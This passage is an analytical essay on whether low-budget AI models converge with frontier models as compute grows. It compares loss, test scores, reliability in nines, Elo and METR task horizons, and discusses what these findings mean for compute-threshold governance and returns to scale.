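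The date when the gap peaks also depends on the year when the fixed budget was enough for a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put that year at 2017 for $1,000, so this gap should have peaked around 2020. For models with seven billion parameters, which they treat as leading in 2023, they expect the peak around 2027. Yet in October 2025 Neil Thompson told Wired, in *The AI Industry’s Scaling Obsession Is Headed for a Cliff* (2025), that things "are very likely to start narrowing" in the next five to ten years. These dates cannot all describe the same gap, so a forecast of convergence is hard to interpret without knowing whose budget it refers to.

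### From loss to test scores

With a loss gap of 0.2, the better model typically gives the token that actually comes next about 22% more probability. To see how such gaps affect benchmark scores, Gundlach and colleagues used MMLU, the older and easier test on which MMLU-Pro builds. They estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to MMLU score, and used the curve to predict the two developers' scores. The predicted scores start close together, move far apart and then converge again.

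They then considered a job with several steps, all of which the model must get right. If it gets each step right with probability s, it gets all p steps right with probability s^p. With two or five steps, the big spender's advantage lasts longer but has a lower peak.

That smaller value is partly an artefact of their data, as they point out. No model in the data scored above 80%, so their curve levels off there, and even the best possible model on that curve would finish a five-step job only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the time. But models can score higher than 80%. GPT-4.5 later got about 86% on the harder MMLU-Pro. With a higher ceiling, the high-budget model would have more room to pull ahead on long jobs before the low-budget model caught up.

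Because any test with a ceiling will eventually show convergence, Gundlach and colleagues added an argument that does without one. Suppose an ideal observer reads human text and sees what probability each model gave to every token. How much text does the observer need to tell which model is better? For a 5% chance of error, their formula comes to

N = 2.65 ÷ gap

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the models become harder and harder to tell apart, because N, the number of tokens an observer needs to distinguish them, grows without limit as the gap closes. But N is still small after twenty years. The observer needs 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, about 30 in year ten, and about 220 in year twenty, which is a longish paragraph. A human reader would need more, and the paper allows for this with a "slowdown" factor. But it also notes that less text would be enough if it dealt with specialised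 knowledge, which is much of what people pay for.

### Running a model instead of training one

Most people pay to use models rather than train them, and for these users the paper predicts much faster convergence. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend a hundred-millionth of a dollar per token. From falling prices, they estimate that this user can run a model nine times larger each year. To be cautious, they used the slowest of several published price trends.

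A model ten times larger should also have ten times as much training data, so it takes a hundred times as much compute to train. The user's effective compute therefore grows about 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8), compared with 14-fold for the frontier. At that rate, the user soon reaches the best existing model and can go no further. Gundlach and colleagues admit that the calculation counts some progress in methods twice, but they consider the error small.

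MIT FutureTech's market data support the claim that models that are cheap to use are catching up. The researchers found that the gap between the best models overall and the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed, although they had expected expensive reasoning to put the top systems far ahead. But a low price for users doesn't mean that training is cheap. A company still has to train the large model, and it decides who may use that model and at what price.

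The paper treats longer reasoning similarly, borrowing a hypothesis from two Epoch AI researchers, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, that compute used to answer questions can substitute for compute used in training. If so, a company that lets its models reason for longer faces the same diminishing returns as one that uses more compute for training. Gundlach told Wired that the trend should be especially pronounced for reasoning models.

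### A simulation, and some data to set beside it

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the curve from past growth rates rather than by training a $1,000 model every year and measuring the gap. They compared only one dated prediction with real models, and it was only moderately accurate. In 2025, the MMLU-Pro gap between seven-billion-parameter models and the best models was about the size they expected, but the largest gap in their data came in 2023–2024, years before the predicted peak.

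Better data on frontier models appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in the simulation, where the big spender's yearly gain shrinks by a third every year. The levels of the two sets of losses are not comparable because they come from different text.

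There may be an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. OpenAI published no matching series for cheap models, so these data cannot show whether the gap itself grew.

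If gw is right, the long-run argument still holds, because it requires only a lower bound on the loss and progress that reaches everyone. Whether progress does reach everyone is a separate dispute. The smooth timetable is harder to defend, because a real company's effective compute can stall and then jump, and a lead that has begun to shrink can grow again.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

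Murray's early sign of convergence was DeepSeek's R1, but the $6 million price is for its predecessor, V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts V3's cost at $5.6 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company counts 2.664 million chip hours for the main training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, all at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total leaves out earlier research, trial runs, and the further training that produced R1.

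R1 was also large, with the same 671 billion parameters as V3. And DeepSeek developed some of its own methods, whereas the low-budget developer in the simulation waits for other people's.

The saving was real, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used better chips and performed no better. The case also allows a rough test of the growth rates in the MIT FutureTech paper. *LLMs4All* puts the training cost of GPT-4 at $50–100 million. V3 came out 21 months later. If the cost of matching a model falls 3.92-fold a year, it would have fallen about elevenfold by then, to between $4.5 million and $9 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is inside that range. This test treats the two models as equals and relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4, but it is a better use of the DeepSeek example than Murray's.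 It supports the assumed pace of progress but doesn't show what a $1,000 model can do.

### How far behind is a $1,000 model?

At the same pace, the cost of matching V3 would fall from $5.6 million to $1,000 in a little over six years, in 2031, when V3 will be long outdated.

Under the formula, the low-budget developer takes b/a, or 1.93, times as long as the big spender to reach any given loss, counting from 2017. A $1,000 model in 2027 should therefore match a frontier model of early 2022, and one in 2037 should match a frontier model of 2027. Between 2027 and 2037, the gap in loss falls from 0.088 to 0.012, but the delay doubles from about five years to almost ten.

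A model five years behind the frontier may be good enough for summarising an email but useless for finding flaws in software that a newer model has already checked. Fogelson and colleagues now warn that convergence "may take a long time" and that frontier models may pull further ahead first. A developer with $1,000 can avoid most of the wait by fine-tuning a model that somebody else has published, but then it is relying on that publisher's large budget.

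### Equal loss, unequal usefulness

Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model practises tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

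Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A low-budget developer who spent those years closing the gap in loss would still have been behind in capability.

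Loss is still informative. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss does not measure success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance people perceive. Loss is a rough guide to performance over long periods, though matching losses are poor proof that two particular models are equally good.

Gundlach and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They expect convergence because all models are approaching the same target, the distribution of human text, and they are uncertain what happens when models learn from their own output or from practice. They also note that a whole ability can depend on a few tokens. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model that cannot do it still predicts text almost as well on average. Their argument about longer reasoning does not answer the objection, because it does not cover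 training that changes what models know how to do.

The paper's result therefore still holds for predicting a fixed body of text, but the step from that result to "little advantage in capabilities" is weak.

### Strategy and the "governance window"

Drawing on the simulation, Jayson Lynch told Murray that companies can treat scale "as a short-term strategy" and should plan how to use their lead while it lasts. Thompson gave Wired milder advice, saying that companies that spend heavily on training should put some of the money into more efficient algorithms.

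Thompson's advice is safer because it holds whether or not anyone catches up. Lynch's advice fits the loss figures, since going from $580,000 to $340 million lowers loss by another 0.024 in year ten. But a company sells what its model can do this year, so a rival that will match it in five years poses little threat to this year's sales.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period in which a few large organisations are well ahead of what everyone else can build. During this period, governments can target rules at a handful of companies, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before they become common. They acknowledge that the window also lets small groups accumulate power. Thompson raised similar trade-offs when presenting their argument in slides for the World Bank. If only big models are capable, a few companies or countries dominate, and protecting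 those models from theft becomes crucial. Capable small models would give better tools to both poorer countries and cybercriminals.

The paper suggests that a safety-minded organisation could gain time for research by investing very heavily. Under the formula, if $1,000 models reach a dangerous ability in year 12, a developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year reaches it in year 6.2, and one whose spending grows tenfold a year reaches it in year 4.5. The faster-growing spending lengthens the lead by 1.7 years, entirely because the ability arrives sooner, since everybody still has it in year 12.

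The argument against relying on compute limits is stronger. The paper cites thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union, above which models attract special attention. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a $1,000 run would not reach 10^26 FLOP until about 2058. Under the paper's other assumptions, though, it would match the frontier models of 2025 in about 2032. The difference comes from better methods, which a count of operations does not measure.

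Training-compute thresholds already have the same weakness when applied to frontier companies. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Gundlach and colleagues propose regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well. They do not explain how a government would do that, and algorithms are much easier to copy than large stocks of chips.

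## The case that the answer depends on the measure

A governance window closes only for capabilities on which low-budget models catch up. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues identify those capabilities. They use the same two developers as in *Meek Models* but replace loss with any measure of performance that depends on compute.

### Which measures close the gap

A measure here is a function P(C) that gives performance for each amount of effective training compute C. It has to be smooth and must never fall as compute grows, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could keep using the old one. If the low-budget developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and the big spender's by a larger factor b, the gap after t years is

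P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every starting compute C₀ and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Otherwise the measure is "mighty". The gap on a mighty measure may stay constant rather than grow.

On any measure with a ceiling, the two developers' scores converge, because both keep rising toward the same maximum. The convergence in loss is a special case of this, because both developers' losses fall toward the same floor.

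For a measure without a ceiling, the outcome depends on how fast it grows. The dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than that, so that P(C) ÷ log log C goes to zero. The case P = log log C shows why. Taking one logarithm turns exponential growth into steady growth:

log(b^t × C₀) = t × log b + log C₀

Taking a second logarithm turns the ratio of two such quantities into a difference, so the gap is

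log[(t × log b + log C₀) ÷ (t × log a + log C₀)]

As t grows, log C₀ matters less, and the gap approaches log(log b ÷ log a). The paper's growth rates are a = 3.8 and b = 11.4, so this limit is 0.60 in natural logarithms. If C₀ is 1, the gap is 0.60 from the first year. If C₀ is 10^20 FLOP, the gap is only 0.17 after ten years and 0.48 after a hundred.

| Measure | What happens to the gap | Type |
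|---|---|---|
| Test score out of 100% | Rises, then shrinks to zero | Meek |
| Square root of log log C | Shrinks to zero, extremely slowly | Meek |
| log log C | Settles at 0.60 | Mighty |
| log C | Grows by 1.1 every year | Mighty |
| C^0.155 | Eventually grows by 46% a year | Mighty |

Log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 as C goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. An unbounded measure that grew slowly enough to be meek would look flat in practice, so for real measures the question is nearly always whether they have a ceiling.

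The rule for unbounded measures assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Without this condition, a measure that rose in increasingly rare steps would be a counterexample. It could grow far more slowly than log log C, but the big spender would still reach every step first, and the gap would reopen each time.

The paper's remaining theorem covers slower growth, in which compute rises as a power of time (t^b against t^a) instead of exponentially. Each measure remains meek or mighty as before, but everything takes longer. The proof replaces time with its logarithm, so at matching rates, power-law growth takes until year 148 to reach the position that exponential growth reaches in year 5.

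Slower growth in the big spender's budget can still change the result. Suppose both budgets grow, but the big spender's stays a hundred times as large as the other. The gap then closes when measured by log log C but stays constant when measured by log C.

### Test scores and nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Unlike a test score, the number of nines has no upper limit. To connect test scores to nines, Fogelson and colleagues extend an argument by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford, who had examined claims that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the jumps exist only because of the metric programmers choose.

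Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. Its accuracy is p^T. The loss above the floor, L, is roughly −log p, so accuracy is e^(−L × T). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is close to L × T, so halving the errors requires halving L. Since L falls with compute C as C^(−α), that takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With α at about 0.155, the factor is about 90. Cutting errors to a tenth, as in going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, takes nearly 3 million times as much compute.

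The next table applies this to two developers whose models both start with a score of 90%.

| Year | Big spender's score | Low-budget score | Gap in points | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 99.76% | 98.68% | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 99.994% | 99.833% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 99.9999% | 99.979% | 0.02 | 2.2 |

In year 30 the two models' scores are almost the same, but the low-budget model makes about 165 times as many mistakes. A student who asks it a few questions a day would not notice the difference. A bank that used the year-20 models for a billion transactions would get about 1.7 million errors from the low-budget model and 55,000 from the other.

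The factor of 90 comes from an idealised derivation that treats tokens as independent and every wrong token as fatal. It can be checked against the February study, which found a gain of 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Near the top of the scale, halving the errors adds about 0.69 log-odds, so on that fit it takes only about 8 times as much compute. Most models in that data were far from the ceiling, so neither figure is a safe guide to the last few errors. But under both estimates, reliability in nines keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, and the gap never closes.

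The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement between the February study and *Meek Models*. The February study measured performance in log-odds, which can rise without limit, while *Meek Models* used loss and test scores, which can improve only up to a limit.

### Win rates and playing strength

Games provide another pair of measures. Fogelson and colleagues measure playing strength with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a number γ such that player i beats player j with probability γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ), as if each player held γ lottery tickets and one draw decided the game. Elo ratings, used in chess, are γ on a logarithmic scale. Several studies of board games found that Elo rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, so γ rises as a power of compute and is mighty. The win rate against a fixed opponent is meek because it cannot pass 100%. Any cheap smartphone can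 now beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants only to do that gains nothing from a stronger program.

The measured gap between two programs depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose that doubling a program's compute doubles its strength, and that both developers' programs start level with a human champion. After five years, the high-budget program beats the champion in 99.9995% of games and the low-budget program does so in 99.9%. When the two programs play each other, the high-budget program wins 99.6% of games.

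Even strength may have a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues had already noted that diminishing returns may come back as players approach perfect play, and Connect Four, one of the games in those studies, has a known perfect strategy. This is a problem for the whole classification because it depends on what happens as compute grows without limit, which nobody can observe, and a line that has been straight so far may still bend.

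### Two engineers and the length of a task

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The other wants to give the model the longest job it can do with a tolerable risk of failure.

As with the multi-step jobs in *Meek Models*, a model that gets each of n steps wrong with probability ε completes the whole job with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the success rate q that the engineer requires gives

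n = log q ÷ log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q ÷ ε

If the required success rate q is 50%, a model with an error rate of 1% per step can complete jobs of about 69 steps. An error rate of 0.1% allows 693 steps, and 0.01% allows 6,931. The value of going from 0.1% to 0.01% depends on how an engineer uses the model. Checking the work every ten steps, she would see the success rate between checks rise from 99.0% to 99.9%. The same improvement makes the model ten times as useful to an engineer who delegates long jobs, because it can complete jobs ten times as long at the same success rate.

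But the delegating engineer's advantage lasts only while there are longer jobs worth handing over, because the low-budget model eventually becomes reliable enough for any job of fixed size. Someone who can split a long job into short pieces and check each one with little effort is also in the same position as the engineer who checks often.

The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which also tested how models handle long tasks. Each model received a list that paired common words with numbers, then was given one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones. This supports the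 claim that near-equal accuracy per step can hide large differences in the length of task models can complete.

The same experiments contradict the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Bigger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In another test, which asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek's V3 managed only a few without writing out its reasoning, while its further-trained successor, R1, managed more than 100. Task length is a powerful measure, but much of this gain came from a training method, which low-budget developers can also benefit from once it spreads.

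### The figure built on METR's task lengths

Fogelson and colleagues used data from METR, the evaluation organisation, to show both outcomes in one example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By its estimate, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

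The figure starts both developers at GPT-4, in March 2023. The frontier developer's horizon doubles every seven months and reaches one hour in early 2025. The low-budget developer follows the same curve at 0.55 times the speed, which is the ratio of log a to log b. For tasks of a fixed length, an S-shaped curve converts each horizon into a probability of success. The code in the paper gives these values.

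| March of | Frontier horizon | Low-budget horizon | Frontier success on a 4-hour task | Low-budget success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 2038 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | 100% | 99.5% |

The gap in success rates peaks at 47 points and then closes, while the gap in horizons reaches about 600 years of nonstop work by 2038. Such numbers are the best reason to heed the caption, which calls the results "stylized estimates, not forecasts". The frontier curve was out of date within months. It gives a horizon of about 8 hours for November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR put the best models at about a working week for that month.

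The low-budget curve is assumed rather than measured. Because it starts at GPT-4, it describes a developer who spends tens of millions of dollars on training every year, rather than the $1,000 in *Meek Models*. The curve also attributes all growth in task length to effective compute. If error per step fell only as fast as loss does in the scaling law, the formula for n implies that the frontier horizon would double every 22 months, three times the doubling time METR found. Models must therefore have become more reliable in ways that loss doesn't capture, or better at correcting their own mistakes. The low-budget curve depends heavily on whether low-budget models share those gains.

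### How well task length measures ability

A time horizon has no ceiling, but METR estimates it from a finite set of tasks, which limits how long a horizon it can measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model was near the limit of the test. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The human timings were also weakest for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

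The trend in time horizons matters more than the individual horizons for whether a gap closes, and it is also more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

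An hour is also not a constant unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On a scale based on difficulty, the frontier's lead would grow more slowly, but it would probably still be large, since even the logarithm of task length rises far faster than log log C.

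The critique *How to game the METR plot* suggests that horizons may add little information to plain accuracy on the same tasks. Fogelson and colleagues would largely agree, since they derive both of their curves from one trend. Converting accuracy into hours puts the same evidence in units that may be closer to what a buyer wants, but it adds no new evidence that the frontier is pulling away.

Hours measured on tests may not be very close to hours of work saved. One of the original study's main authors explained in a January note for METR (2026) that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. Results at work can also be much worse than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the task length that models complete 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 and 41 times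 too high. An engineer delegating work to AI should therefore be wary of treating a lead in test hours as an equal lead in hours of work saved.

A measure can also be mighty in training compute but behave like a meek one in inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. Task length is an example. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord that found sharply diminishing returns when models used more compute on METR's tasks. A developer may therefore be unable to gain a lasting lead in task length just by using more inference compute.

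### Convergence without a date

The theorem about bounded measures is almost true by definition, because two scores that keep rising towards the same ceiling must end up close together. Fogelson and colleagues say that it follows immediately from a standard theorem, but defend it as useful because so many measures of AI are bounded. It is a fair warning against concluding from two converging test scores that the models have become equally capable, but it doesn't help predict when low-budget models will catch up.

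Under the figure's formula, the gap in success rates peaks later and higher for longer tasks. For four-minute tasks, it peaks at about 10 points in early 2025. For one-hour tasks, the peak is 34 points in late 2026, and for four-hour tasks it is 47 points around the start of 2028. Extending the formula to a 160-hour job, roughly a working month, gives a peak of 74 points in late 2031. All these measures are meek, but a company that needed month-long jobs done would face a widening gap for years. The researchers accept this, and write that until the gap closes the world may look much as it would under a mighty measure.

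They also respond to doubts about their assumptions. If leading companies keep some of their methods secret, low-budget models improve more slowly but still catch up on meek measures in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. If revenue doesn't keep up with spending, the big spender's budget may stop growing exponentially, and the compute gap may itself shrink. They therefore regard revenue as an especially important measure of AI capability and call for research on how it grows with compute.

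### When only the best model wins

Some rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework cannot describe such a prize, because who wins depends on several developers' models at once and can change after a very small improvement. On a bounded measure, the frontier model's lead shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the frontier developer could keep winning forever.

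They reply that chance often affects who comes first, in which case one can model the expected reward with win rates or Elo. The year-20 models in the table of test scores illustrate this. If a buyer sets 1,000 new questions, the big spender's model wins outright about four times in five, although its expected score is only 0.16 points higher. With 100 questions, the two models tie more than four times in five, so a small lead is worth a lot only to a buyer who can detect it.

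In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that AI is no longer a winner-takes-all business if the top model's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, really has fallen from 26% to 6%. He makes this conditional on the index being the right measure. That condition is crucial because an index of this kind has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage lead without changing any model. And where buyers want only the best, a model with a 6% lead can still take the whole market.

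The same distinction applies to dangerous capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms become possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Low-budget developers' models may eventually pass it too, and restricting their compute would only delay this. But the success of an attack on a computer network also depends on how good the defender's model is. A low-budget model that could break into today's systems might fail against defenders who use the best model available by then.

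## Whether returns to compute are falling at the frontier

How long a frontier developer can stay ahead depends partly on how much it gains from its next tenfold increase in training compute. If that gain is shrinking, the leaders will eventually have little reason to build bigger models. The February study has the most direct evidence on whether it is shrinking, but the evidence is mixed, and even the basic arithmetic can be interpreted in several ways.

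### One tenfold increase, described several ways

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a model's score, whatever the model's starting point. The table applies this to the top two models in their data.

| | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 30.2% | 84.6% |
| Score after | 48.8% | 92.4% |
| Gain in points | 18.6 | 7.8 |
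| Share of errors removed | 27% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Extra compute (FLOP) | 7.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

A tenfold increase in compute would add less than half as many points to GPT-4.5's score as to Llama 2 70B's. It would remove a larger share of GPT-4.5's errors, half compared with about a quarter for Llama 2 70B. The gain in log-odds would be the same for both models because the study's formula assumes a straight line. The return per unit of compute would be far lower for GPT-4.5, since its tenfold increase would take nearly 5,000 times as much extra compute by the study's figures.

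All of these descriptions are correct. Someone who has to find and fix a model's mistakes will care that there are half as many, while someone paying for the chips will care about the last row. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces a chart OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. The chart's caption says performance "smoothly improves" with compute. The improvement looks steady because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost.

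A drop in the log-odds gain per tenfold increase in compute would be more informative than falling returns in points or per dollar, which scaling laws already predict. It would mean that developers now get less from extra compute than earlier models gave them reason to expect.

### Weaker returns among the larger models

The February study includes a test of this kind, although the main text gives it little emphasis. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and fitted the regression to each half separately.

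| Models | Log-odds per tenfold increase (standard error) | 84.6% would become | Compute needed to halve errors from 84.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 92.4% | 10 times |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 (0.142) | 93.0% | 8 times |
| Their 61 smaller models | 1.096 (0.240) | 94.3% | 5 times |
| Their 61 larger models | 0.467 (0.116) | 89.8% | 47 times |

The line is less than half as steep among the larger models. Taken at face value, halving their errors would require 47 times the compute instead of ten times.

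The gap between the two slopes is 0.63, about 2.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. That would normally be statistically significant, but the standard errors may be unreliable here. They allow for similarities among models from the same company, which requires data from many companies. The data cover only ten, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half. The slope for the larger models is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.69, so halving GPT-4.5's errors could take anywhere from 13 to 1,800 times the compute.

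Other coefficients for the larger models suggest that the regression did not clearly separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. The estimated contribution of shared algorithmic progress reaches 0.80 log-odds by the last period. At a slope of 0.467, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51, compared with 7.5 for the full sample. Large models were growing while methods were improving, so if the regression overestimates the effect of the date, it will underestimate the effect of compute.

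The developer effects are even stranger. In the full sample, Nvidia ties with Microsoft as the most efficient developer. Among the larger models, Nvidia appears to be the baseline, and every other major developer is at least 2 log-odds above it. This would make even the next least efficient company more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That ratio is implausible, so the slope estimated from the same sample doesn't warrant much confidence.

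If the lower slope is right anyway, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compared with 2.9 under the full-sample slope. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but better methods would matter considerably more than the study's headline suggests. The paper's finding of weaker returns is therefore hard to reconcile with its 80–90% figure.

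### Three reasons the line might look too flat

Random errors in the compute figures would flatten the fitted line even if returns were constant. If the models lay exactly on a sloping line, moving each one left or right at random would spread the points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line would be flatter. The sixteen models with estimated compute include the largest proprietary ones, so most of this error probably falls in the upper half.

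Systematic overestimates of compute for the largest models would have a similar effect. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, considers the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was to use in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and estimates the largest training run there at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues assign that much compute to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on far fewer and older chips. With Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5, the gap in training compute between it and Llama 2 70B shrinks from 3.7 orders of magnitude to 1.9, and a line through the two models becomes about twice as steep.

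Faulty test questions may also make returns appear to fall. Log-odds correct for a ceiling of 100%, but a test with some wrong official answers has a lower ceiling. If 5% of the questions were faulty, no model could score above 95%. A tenfold increase in compute that multiplied the odds of success on the sound questions by 2.2 would then raise a score of 84.6% only to 90.0%. The measured gain would fall from 0.79 log-odds to 0.49, close to the slope for the larger models, even though the model had improved just as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the larger models score well below 84.6%. Starting from 60%, the same faulty questions would only reduce the gain to 0.70.

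Finally, developers may get less out of large models because they have fewer chances to tune them. Mertens and colleagues found weak, statistically insignificant signs that companies focusing on smaller models use compute more efficiently, and suggest that repeated experiments are easier at small scale. If the relationship is real, companies do get lower returns to compute at the frontier, but the cause is the expense of repeated experiments, which cheaper chips would reduce.

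### No sign of a fall over time

Using all 809 models, the researchers also let the slope differ between periods to test whether better methods had changed how strongly performance responds to compute, rather than multiplying every model's effective compute by the same factor. The slope was 0.642 for models released up to September 2023, 0.770 in the middle period and 0.802 in the last.

Those increases point the opposite way from the comparison by size, but neither is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change by the last period runs from about −0.22 to +0.54, so the data are compatible with a slope that fell by a third and with one that nearly doubled.

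This test is also weak evidence about the frontier, because most of the 809 models are small, open-weight and far from the best of their time. If returns had fallen only for the dozen largest models, the overall average would hardly have changed. The comparison by size covers larger models but combines all dates. A test for falling returns at the frontier would have to separate the larger models by date, and 61 models are too few for that.

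The February evidence weakly suggests that returns are lower among large models, but this could be wrong for several plausible reasons. The evidence doesn't support the claim that returns have recently dropped.

### What the frontier has done since

The best models have improved a great deal since the period covered by the study's data. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is about four months of progress at that pace. Epoch AI judged the new score to be above the trend.

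To get from a faster rise to a return on compute, one has to split the yearly gain into its parts:

yearly gain = (gain per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year) + gain from everything else

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw compute of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, or 0.55 orders of magnitude. If compute caused all of the trend in the index, each tenfold increase added about 25 points. If it caused half, each added about 13. The index can't be used to tell which is right, because it combines test results and has no data on how developers achieved them. If Fable 5.2, like most Claude models of 2026, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a larger training run may explain little of the record.

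METR's assessment of Anthropic, also from November 2026, raises the same difficulty. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports in one line that evaluators say Anthropic's pace has doubled, which a reader could easily take to mean that compute now yields twice as much improvement. But METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, which belongs under "everything else" in the formula.

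The pace could double even if returns to compute were falling. Suppose compute and other causes each accounted for half of the old pace, and compute kept growing at the same rate. If the return to compute then halved, the other causes would have to contribute three and a half times as much as before to double the total. That is a large increase, but the kind of cause METR proposes could produce it. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

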